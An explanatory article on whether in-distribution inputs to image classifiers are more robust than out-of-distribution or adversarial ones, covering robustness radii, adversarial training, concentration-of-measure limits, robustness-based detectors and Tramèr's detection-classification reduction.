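# Whether in-distribution inputs are more robust than out-of-distribution inputs

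## What does it mean for one input to be more robust than another?

A classifier's robustness at a given input is how much that input can change before the classifier gives a different answer. *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in the subject to the discovery by Szegedy and co-workers that a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. Some later defences estimate the smallest change that would alter the model's output on an incoming image, and treat the image as suspect if that change is very small.

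Such defences rest on the robustness assumption that in-distribution inputs, those from the same distribution as the training data, have higher robustness than out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs. Most of the evidence about this assumption comes from image classifiers. Whether the assumption is true depends a good deal on what "higher" means, how one measures robustness, and which inputs one compares.

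### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, usually by computing a score for every label and picking the label with the highest score. An image is a list of pixel values, so each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and the surfaces between the regions form its decision boundary.

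The robustness radius of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently:

ρ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the classifier, δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) call this quantity the robustness of the classifier at the point x. One input is more robust than another if its radius is larger. Zhao and colleagues define an equivalent comparison using two distance thresholds.

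The definition uses the label the model predicts, even if that label is wrong. Some papers, such as *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), instead set the radius to zero wherever the model's prediction is wrong. That convention suits a test of accuracy under attack, but it doesn't work for inputs with no correct label, such as a picture of a truck given to a classifier of cats and dogs.

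Measuring distance also requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Moving one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three norms. Shifting every value by 1/255, one brightness level in a standard image file, has size 0.004 in ℓ∞, about 0.22 in ℓ2 and about 12 in ℓ1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of size 1.0 in ℓ2 could move one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

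### A linear example

For a linear classifier with two labels, the radius has an exact formula. The classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and the sign of the result decides the label. The boundary is flat, and the ℓ2 distance to it is

ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Let w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ‖w‖ = 5. At the point (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the radius is 20/5 = 4. At the point (1, 1) the score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and the radius is 2/5 = 0.4. Both points get the positive label, but the first is ten times as robust. The shortest path from the second point to the boundary is perpendicular to it. This is the change (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4 and leads to (0.76, 0.68), where the score is zero and any further step in the same direction changes the label.

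The formula includes the classifier and the point but not the training data, so any link between familiarity and robustness must come from where training happens to put the boundary.

The choice of norm can change which of two inputs is more robust. For ℓ∞, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute weights, here 7, so the two radii shrink to 2.86 and 0.29. Their order stays the same because both points have the same flat boundary. Suppose instead that one point has a score of 1 and a boundary with weights (1, 0), and another has a score of 1.6 and a boundary with weights (1, 1). Their radii are 1 and 1.13 in ℓ2, which makes the second point more robust, but 1 and 0.8 in ℓ∞, which makes the first more robust. Deep networks have many boundaries, most of them curved, so a claim that one group of inputs is more robust than another is incomplete without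 the norm.

### Estimating the radius

No such formula exists for a deep network. Computing the radius exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Even checking one fixed distance is slow. Zhao and colleagues report that a prize-winning verification program needed more than 100 seconds on average to check a single robustness property of a four-layer network. Practical work therefore relies on measured robustness, mostly using three kinds of estimate.

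An attack searches for a small change to the input that flips the label. The DeepFool attack treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The size of the change it finds is an upper bound on the radius, because a smaller change may also flip the label. The number of steps or the time an attack needs can serve as a proxy for the radius that takes less computation.

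A certified radius is a proved lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. Cohen and colleagues derive one for a "smoothed" classifier, which returns the label that the network gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the most common label has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.64. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

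Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the CLEVER score in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The score divides the predicted label's lead over its nearest rival by a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which that lead can change near the input. If a lead of 2 can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.4, the same distance as for the point (1, 1) above. The steepest rate in a deep network is unknown, so CLEVER samples slopes around the input and extrapolates to their maximum. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes this extrapolation as fitting a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima, and taking its end point. CLEVER therefore estimates a lower bound on the distance to a label change but does not prove it.

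### Stable labels and stable scores

Some detectors never ask whether the label changes. They watch a number, such as the model's confidence, and ask how far a small change to the input can move it. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure the largest shift in a score g within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that they allow:

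Δ(x) = the largest |g(x) − g(x + δ)| over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An input with a small Δ has high score robustness, but an input can have this without a large radius, and vice versa. For example, a two-label model might give an image 99% confidence, and the worst small change might lower this to 55% without changing the label. Another image might start at 52% for "cat" and fall to 48% under the worst change. The label then flips, but the confidence in the top label stays between 50% and 52%.

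A change of ℓ2 size 0.1 can move the linear classifier's raw score by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 at any point. The points (3, 4) and (1, 1) therefore have the same score robustness, even though their radii differ tenfold. Evidence about one of these quantities does not necessarily apply to the other.

### The inputs under comparison

Studies of the robustness assumption compare several kinds of input, and the phrase "out-of-distribution" does not always refer to the same ones.

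| Kind of input | Example for a classifier of cats and dogs | Does a right label exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | A cat photograph from the training set | Yes |
| Test input | A new cat photograph from the same source | Yes |
| Shifted input | A blurred cat photograph | Yes |
| Unfamiliar-class input | A photograph of a truck | No |
| Random noise | Pixel values from a random-number generator | No |
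| Adversarial example | A cat photograph with a faint pattern that makes the model answer "dog" | Yes |
| Backdoored input | A cat photograph with a small sticker that an attacker taught the model to read as "dog" | Yes |

Training and test inputs are both in-distribution, but training adjusts the model's weights to fit only the training inputs. Shifted inputs, inputs from unfamiliar classes and noise are all out-of-distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) distinguish semantic shift, which introduces new classes, from covariate shift, which changes how known classes look. They count adversarial examples as covariate shifts and place them closer to ordinary data than any change of style or setting.

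This difference matters when reading results because papers use "OOD" for both kinds of input. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for images of familiar objects with altered brightness, blur and similar distortions, and a good model should classify those correctly. Chen and colleagues use it for test images from other datasets, where any confident answer is a mistake. Within this second group, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) follows the OpenOOD benchmark in distinguishing near-OOD data, which differ from the training data mainly in meaning, from far-OOD data, which also differ clearly in domain or appearance.

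Attackers can intervene during training or at test time. An adversarial example is a test-time attack, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds images with a trigger, such as a sticker, and a chosen label to the training set, and the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that protection against one of these attacks may not help against the other. The table also leaves out some mixed cases. An attacker can alter a truck photograph so that a detector of unfamiliar images misses it, or build a synthetic image from scratch that the model classifies wrongly with high confidence. *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2023) includes the second kind of input among its categories.

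### Training against bounded perturbations

Much of the evidence concerns models that underwent adversarial training, that is, training on the worst perturbation found within a budget ε around each training input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) from D of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

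Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for the data distribution, y for the correct label of x, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack that looks for the permitted change to x that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small. Recent work, such as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), starts from the same form.

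Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a point near x and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the permitted ball around x, the procedure moves the point back to the ball. After a fixed number of steps, training updates the weights using the altered image and the correct label y.

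If the worst loss around an input is low enough, no permitted change flips the label, so the input's radius is at least ε. But the objective averages this loss only over D, so it favors large radii around inputs like the training data and favors neither robustness nor fragility elsewhere.

### Three versions of the assumption

The weakest version of the robustness assumption is that in-distribution inputs have a larger mean radius than bad inputs, where "bad" inputs are those the defence is meant to stop. Chen and colleagues also compare averages, but they use score shifts instead of radii, and observe that the score shift Δ is larger on average for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones.

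A detector needs more than that, because it must judge inputs one at a time. In the threshold version, some cut-off τ separates the groups, with most in-distribution inputs above it and most bad inputs below. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input has a higher radius than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, is the share of bad inputs that pass when the cut-off is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Some papers swap the two groups, so that FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the bad ones.

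The strictest version, the empty-region version, is that no bad input has a radius above τ, for some τ low enough to let ordinary inputs through. This covers every input that could reach the model, including those not in any test set.

An invented example shows that one version of the claim can hold while others fail. Suppose five in-distribution inputs have radii 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, and five out-of-distribution inputs have radii 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. The means are 0.7 and 0.6, so the claim about averages holds. But a detector based on these radii would perform poorly. The in-distribution input has the larger radius in 15 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. With only five in-distribution inputs, passing 95% of them means passing all five, so the cut-off must be 0.2. That lets through four of the five out-of-distribution inputs, an FPR@95 of 80%. The empty-region version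 also fails, because the most robust of the ten inputs is out-of-distribution and any cut-off that rejects it also rejects every in-distribution input.

If we replace the five bad inputs with a hundred, ninety-nine with radius 0.1 and one with radius 1.5, the AUROC rises to 0.99 and FPR@95 falls to 1%. The detector would look excellent on a benchmark, and it is excellent if bad inputs arrive by accident, in the same proportions as in the test set. But an attacker who finds the input with radius 1.5 can send it repeatedly, and the detector will accept it each time.

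A defence against an attacker therefore needs the empty-region definition. Mądry and colleagues similarly argue that a defence's guarantee has to cover a whole class of attacks, because nobody can be sure that a known attack finds the worst input. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues instead that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and proposes that a network be robust with high probability over inputs from a non-adversarial distribution. That standard is sensible for a camera in fog, but it gives no assurance when somebody is choosing the inputs, because they no longer follow the distribution used to compute the probability.

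Which parts of the input space must be free of bad inputs depends on what the attacker can submit. An attacker who can only alter genuine photographs by at most ε can't use bad inputs farther away, but one who can submit any array of pixels can search the whole input space. In both cases, the detector compares an estimate of the input's robustness radius with a cut-off, so bad inputs must be absent wherever measured robustness is high. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can try to manipulate this estimate as well as the label.

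## Why might training make its own data the most robust?

Zhao and colleagues, whose detector flags images with unusual robustness, explain the assumption by how networks learn. Training repeatedly lowers the loss on ordinary images, which moves them away from the decision boundary. Adversarial examples are not part of training, and most lie just across the boundary from the image the attacker started with. Backdoored images are included in training, and Zhao and colleagues expect them to be more robust than ordinary ones because one trigger must work on many different images. On this account, robustness depends on whether training included an input, so training can make a harmful input robust too.

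### Margins in ordinary training

Most classifiers are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. With two labels, this loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. The loss is 0.31 when m is 1, 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.007 when m is 5. It never reaches zero, so increasing m still lowers the loss a little even after the model classifies every training image correctly.

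A bigger lead does not always mean a bigger robustness radius. In the linear example above, doubling the weights and the constant raises the score at (3, 4) from 20 to 40, but it also raises ‖w‖ from 5 to 10. This lowers the loss without moving the boundary, so the radius is still 4.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent moves a linear classifier's boundary towards the maximum-margin separator, the flat boundary whose distance to the nearest training point is as large as possible. The result holds if the steps are small enough and some flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes of training points. This happens because each point's influence on training shrinks exponentially as its lead grows. If two points have leads of 2 and 4, the first has about 7 times as much influence. Tripling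 the weights raises the leads to 6 and 12, and the ratio to about 400. Eventually only the nearest points have a noticeable influence, and training on them moves the boundary away from them.

The process is slow because the gap to the best possible margin shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the loss falls a thousandfold over those same steps.

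Even in this ideal setting, the theorem doesn't establish the robustness assumption. It concerns the smallest radius among the training points, but a linear classifier's radius grows without limit as an input moves away from the boundary. The point (30, 40) has a radius of 49, compared with 4 for (3, 4), even if no training point is near it. Robustness is lowest in the gap between the classes and highest far beyond the training data.

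For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues could apply the theorem only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active units has settled. They also describe follow-up work on a wider class of models, but the margin in that work is relative to the size of the weights, and nobody had a general way to convert it into a distance between images. The choice of optimiser also matters, since Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, did not find the maximum-margin separator even on a simple linear problem.

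In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained a deep network that ended up with a much smaller margin than it could have had. The classes in their data could be separated in two ways. Along one direction, the classes alternated in bands 10 units apart, so a set of parallel boundaries could stay 5 units from every point. Along another, a single flat boundary could separate the classes but would pass within about 1 unit of them. The trained network used the single boundary. It used the parallel boundaries only when the researchers moved the classes much closer together along the second direction. Training seems to have favoured a simple boundary over one farther from the data.

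### What adversarial training leaves open

Adversarial training changes the radius more directly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that the effect can be concentrated on the images that were attacked. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced 100 training images with versions that DeepFool had pushed across the boundary. They then trained the network a little further, keeping the correct labels. The distance to the boundary along the attacked direction rose sharply for those 100 images but changed far less for 1,000 untouched training images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

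This is fairly good evidence that training can make chosen inputs more robust than others. But it does not follow that inputs far from the training data are fragile, because the objective does not cover them. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the training points are −1 and +1 with different labels, and ε is 0.5. The objective then covers only the intervals from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. A classifier with one boundary, at 0, makes no mistakes there, and it gives the input 10 a radius of 10, ten times that of either training point. A second classifier with the same boundary at 0 and further boundaries every 0.1 from 2 onwards also makes no mistakes there, but it gives every input beyond 2 a radius of at most 0.05.

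Both classifiers are equally good by the standard of adversarial training, so what happens far from the data depends on how the network extrapolates. The experiments in *Hold me tight!* suggest that networks learn the first kind of classifier. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only where the training data contain features that distinguish the classes, so large regions without data would have no boundaries.

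Adversarial training also affects robustness to changes it doesn't train on. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training were almost entirely in low spatial frequencies (gradual variations across an image), but the distance to the decision boundary grew most in high frequencies (fine detail).

### Stepping off the data manifold

Pixel arrays that look like real images form a thin, curved set that researchers often call the data manifold. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu et al., 2019) describes a commonly accepted explanation in which adversarial examples lie off this manifold. In this explanation, the model has no training data off the manifold, so its behaviour there is arbitrary and an attacker can exploit it.

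Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tested something close to this. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image, as a substitute for the manifold. For each generated image, they looked for the smallest change that altered the classifier's label, first among changes that gave another image the generator can produce, and then among all changes. The table gives the 25th percentile of the sizes of these changes on CIFAR-10, as a share of a typical image's norm.

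| Classifier | Change must stay on the manifold | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The nearest boundary was usually off the manifold, as the explanation implies. For the standard Wide ResNet, it was about thirty times closer than the nearest boundary along the manifold. Adversarial training reduced that ratio to about four, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 3.9% to 16.0%. However, changes of less than 1% were enough to cross a boundary even on the manifold, so leaving the manifold can't fully explain why small changes fool the classifier. The generator also only roughly models real photographs.

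The off-manifold explanation also does little to show that natural images are robust. If an adversarial example lies a short distance from a natural image, the boundary between them is close to both, so the explanation accounts for natural images being easy to attack. For inputs much farther from natural images, arbitrary behaviour might mean many closely spaced boundaries or one label across a huge region.

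Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a classifier need not be especially fragile off the manifold. Any classifier can be modified to label an input x′ by finding the nearest image x* that the generator can produce and returning the label of x*. Suppose x′ gets a different label from some generated image x. Since x* is at least as close to x′ as x is, the distance from x to x* is at most twice the distance from x to x′. So if reaching another label along the manifold takes a change of at least r, reaching one in any direction takes a change of at least r/2. Finding the nearest image takes a lot of computation and requires an accurate generator, but the proof shows that fragility off the manifold is a property of particular classifiers.

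### Why natural images may sit near a boundary

Opposing theories hold that natural images are close to a decision boundary no matter how the classifier is trained. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in high-dimensional spaces almost all points lie close to any region that holds a sizable share of the probability.

The proofs use isoperimetric inequalities. The oldest is that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with the same area. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the version for Gaussian data. Among regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows least when every point within a distance ε of the region is added to it. Flat boundaries are therefore the best case for robustness, and a limit that holds for them holds for every classifier.

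Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and each of two labels covers half the probability. If the boundary between the labels is flat, 95% of inputs lie within a distance of 2 from it, because the distance depends on only one coordinate. With any other boundary, the share is at least as high. This distance does not depend on d, but the typical length of an input is about √d. For these inputs, the change needed to switch the label is therefore at most about 20% of the typical length when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000.

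Fawzi and colleagues extend this to images by assuming that a smooth generator produces them from Gaussian random numbers. If a step of size 1 in the random numbers moves the image by at most L, and there are two equally common labels, then at least 95% of images lie within 2L of an image with the other label. This is worrying only if L is small compared with √d, and it applies to real images only to the extent that such a generator describes them.

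Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. Their images are points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier assigns a label to every point, that label c covers at most half the cube, and that the probability density of class c never exceeds some number U, where a density of 1 everywhere would mean perfectly uniform data. A random image from class c is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

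1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For uniform data and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small, since the diagonal of the cube for a 32 by 32 colour image is about 55. But real classes are far from uniform. If a class fills a cube half as wide in each of the 3,072 dimensions, U is 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, a third of the diagonal. The formula is also uninformative for the small ℓ∞ perturbations common in adversarial training, unless the label covers only a tiny part of the cube.

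Shafahi and colleagues accept that the spread of the data matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarged the handwritten digits in MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the length of the image. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the photographs' greater variety. Nobody knows the true value of U for a real image class.

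The measured radii also fall far below the theoretical limit. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculate a limit at the 25th percentile of 10% of a typical image's norm, fifty times the radius their adversarially trained network achieved. Some of the difference may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness. Still, concentration alone doesn't explain how fragile these networks are.

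*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that convolutional networks of any constant depth with random weights have adversarial examples. These networks have no training data, so inputs can be close to a decision boundary even when none are more familiar to the network than others.

These results limit how robust natural images can be, but they don't compare natural images with other inputs. The robustness assumption could still be true if other inputs were closer to a boundary. The results also create a problem for detectors that reject fragile inputs. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid the limits in their theorems, but an attacker could then push ordinary images into the "don't know" region.

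Yu and colleagues base a detector on the theory. They expect a natural image to resist random noise but to change label after a few steps of a gradient-guided attack, so they treat an image that needs many steps as suspect. Zhao and colleagues instead expect an adversarial example to need only a few steps. Their rule can catch adversarial examples that barely cross the boundary, while the rule of Yu and colleagues can catch those deep inside the wrong region. Only the rule of Zhao and colleagues depends on natural images being hard to attack.

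### Directions that do not affect the label

An image can resist noise and still be easy to attack because its distance to the decision boundary depends on direction. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reports that the boundary is far from a typical image in most random directions but very close in a few.

*Hold me tight!* connects the directions in which the decision boundary is close to the features that separate the classes. In one experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions. The label depended on one direction, and the other 99 contained random noise. The trained network's median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when changes were limited to the other 99, and 102 when they were limited to three directions chosen randomly from those 99.

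The same pattern appeared in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the boundary was close in low frequencies and far away in high ones. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained again, the directions in which the boundary was close largely moved with the data. So the pattern came from the images, not just from the architecture.

An input can move arbitrarily far from the training data without reducing its radius if it moves in a direction that never affects the label. In the linear example, moving from (3, 4) by 1,000 times (4, −3) leads to (4003, −2996), which still has a score of 20 and a radius of 4. Real networks are only approximately insensitive to such directions, but the effect can be large. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images without their high frequencies, and its accuracy was only about 3% lower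 on the sharper originals. A network trained on the originals classified just 27% of the filtered images correctly. The shift was between the same two sets of images in both cases, but only the second network had learned to use the high frequencies.

### Predictions for each kind of input

The arguments lead to different expectations about the robustness radius.

| Argument | Training inputs | Test inputs | Shifted inputs | Unfamiliar-class inputs |
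|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Smallest radius as large as possible, in the linear case | Similar if close to training inputs | Lower towards another class, higher away from it | High or low, with no upper limit |
| Adversarial training | At least ε where training succeeds | At least ε only if the robustness generalises | No guarantee outside the budget | No guarantee |
| Off-manifold | High | High | Lower if the shift leaves the manifold | Low, if the manifold covers only known classes |
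| Concentration of measure | Low if the data are spread out | Same limit as for training inputs | Low if the data are spread out | Low if the data are spread out and no label dominates |
| Margins by direction | Low along useful features, high elsewhere | Same as for training inputs | Unchanged if the shift affects only unused features | Depends on which class features appear |

Only the off-manifold argument predicts low robustness for unfamiliar classes in general, and its prediction depends on how the manifold is defined. For example, a photograph of a truck is off the manifold of cat and dog images but on the manifold of natural images.

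Random noise is a useful test of the concentration argument because uniform noise has U = 1. If a classifier has ten labels and none covers more than half the cube, the formula implies that at least 99.7% of noise images are within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from an image with another label. If the classifier gives nearly all noise the same label, the formula no longer applies to that label, and most noise images could be more robust than any photograph in the training set.

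## What can be proved about adversarial inputs of bounded size?

If an adversarial example differs from the natural image it came from by at most ε, a short proof partly answers which of the two is more robust. Theories about training do not settle this question. The proof uses only the definition of the robustness radius, so it holds for every classifier, with or without adversarial training.

### Two radii within one budget

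Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly, and let x′ be an altered version, at most ε away, that gets a different label. Every point closer to x than ρ(x) has the same label as x, so these points form a ball with a single label. A second ball, of radius ρ(x′), surrounds x′. The balls cannot overlap, because a point in both would need two labels. On the straight line from x to x′, the two radii must therefore fit end to end:

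ρ(x) + ρ(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

This holds in any norm, provided that the radii and the budget are measured in the same one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves the equivalent fact that two points with different labels are more than 2r apart if the label is constant within distance r of each point.

The radii of the original and altered points can add up to the full distance between them, as they do for the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and constant −5. The point (1, 1) has a radius of 0.4. Moving it by 1 straight towards the boundary gives (0.4, 0.2), which has a score of −3 and a radius of 0.6, so the altered point is more robust than the original. Moving (3, 4), which has a radius of 4, by 5 in the same direction gives (0, 0), which has a radius of only 1.

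So x′ must be less robust than x whenever ρ(x) is more than ε/2, but it may be more robust than x when ρ(x) is less than ε/2.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 on its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The radii in the following examples are hypothetical. If x has a radius of 1/255, an attacker may need to move it only 1/255 to reach the boundary, which leaves 7/255 for moving away from the boundary on the other side. The adversarial version can then have a radius of up to 7/255, seven times that of x. If x has a radius of 6/255, the adversarial version can have a radius of at most 2/255, a third of that of x. If x has a radius above 8/255, no adversarial version exists within the budget.

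These are upper limits, and an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves x′ almost on the boundary, however robust its source was. Yu and colleagues' detector is designed to find adversarial examples far inside the region of the wrong label, and the inequality shows that only fragile sources can produce them.

Adversarial training makes the assumption safer because it increases the radii of natural images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fawzi and colleagues. It need not directly make adversarial examples more fragile, since a larger radius around the original image leaves less of the allowed perturbation for moving past the boundary.

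### Rejecting inputs at half the budget

The inequality compares an adversarial example with its own source, but a detector receives only the submitted image. An adversarial example with a radius of 2/255 can be less robust than its source, at 6/255, but more robust than another natural image, at 1/255. The detector therefore needs a fixed cut-off, and the inequality suggests ε/2. The detector rejects any input with a radius of ε/2 or less and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

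Suppose x is a correctly classified natural image with a radius above ε/2, and an attacker submits an input x′ within ε of it. If x′ passes the detector, its radius is also above ε/2. The midpoint between x and x′ is at most ε/2 from each, so it has the same label as both. The label of x′ is therefore correct. The attacker may be able to get x′ rejected, but can't get it accepted with a wrong label.

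The guarantee does not extend to fragile natural images. With ε = 8/255, the cut-off is 4/255, so the detector rejects a natural image with a radius of 1/255. But an adversarial version of that image may have a radius of 7/255, which the detector would accept, so an attacker who can choose the source image will choose a fragile one. The empty-region version of the robustness assumption holds around natural images with a radius above ε/2 and can fail around the rest.

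### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images is equivalent to classifying them correctly, if one ignores computing time and halves the maximum size of the alterations for classification. Detection seems easier because a detector can reject an altered image without working out what it originally showed.

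The midpoint argument proves one direction. If a classifier gives the correct label everywhere within ε/2 of 70% of natural images, the ε/2 rule turns it into a detector that accepts those images and rejects every input within ε of them that the classifier mislabels.

The other direction starts with a detector of any design. Suppose it accepts a natural image x with the correct label and rejects every image within ε of x that it would mislabel. An attacker now changes x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the label is correct. If it rejects the image, a search within ε/2 of the altered image can find one that it accepts, because x itself is in range. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct too. The detector and the search together make a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without rejecting anything.

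Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. For example, if a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits in 000, but a majority vote corrects the error only if one bit has flipped.

The theorem's practical implications are limited because both constructions search a ball of radius ε/2 around the input, which takes too much computation to be practical for a deep network. So a good detector does not give engineers a usable robust classifier. One might also object that a very slow classifier could easily be more robust than today's fast ones, in which case the theorem would give no reason to doubt claims made about a detector.

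Tramèr replies that the search needs no additional training data, and that data seem to limit robustness more than computation does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its failures are on new images. Earlier work also proved that greater robustness requires more data, regardless of computing power, for one artificial task with Gaussian classes. Tramèr treats this as evidence for the claim, but leaves open whether unlimited computation at test time could help.

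The reduction is therefore most useful as a check on published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data had about 79% at 4/255 in 2021. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.45, while the best classifier had 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so it was more likely that the tests had missed stronger attacks than that all 12 detectors were as robust as claimed.

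Proven robustness results closely match the factor of two. A certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

### How many natural images the detector rejects

The ε/2 detector rejects every natural image with a radius of ε/2 or less. The share of natural images that it accepts and labels correctly is the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, which is the share of test images labeled correctly under every change of size up to ε/2.

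RobustBench estimates robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, and lists a lower figure if another attack produces one. Its CIFAR leaderboards use 8/255, which is the cut-off for a detector with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the figures from April 2026. The last column, the difference between the two accuracies, is the share of test images that the classifier gets right but the detector would reject.

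| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| CIFAR-10, top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |
| CIFAR-100, top entry | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56% |

With the ordinary classifier, the detector would reject every image that the classifier labels correctly. With the best adversarially trained one, it would reject a fifth of all CIFAR-10 test images even though the classifier labels them correctly, plus any misclassified images with small radii. RobustBench shows a much higher rate of rejecting correctly labeled images on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. These rejection rates are minimums because, as Croce and colleagues note, attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

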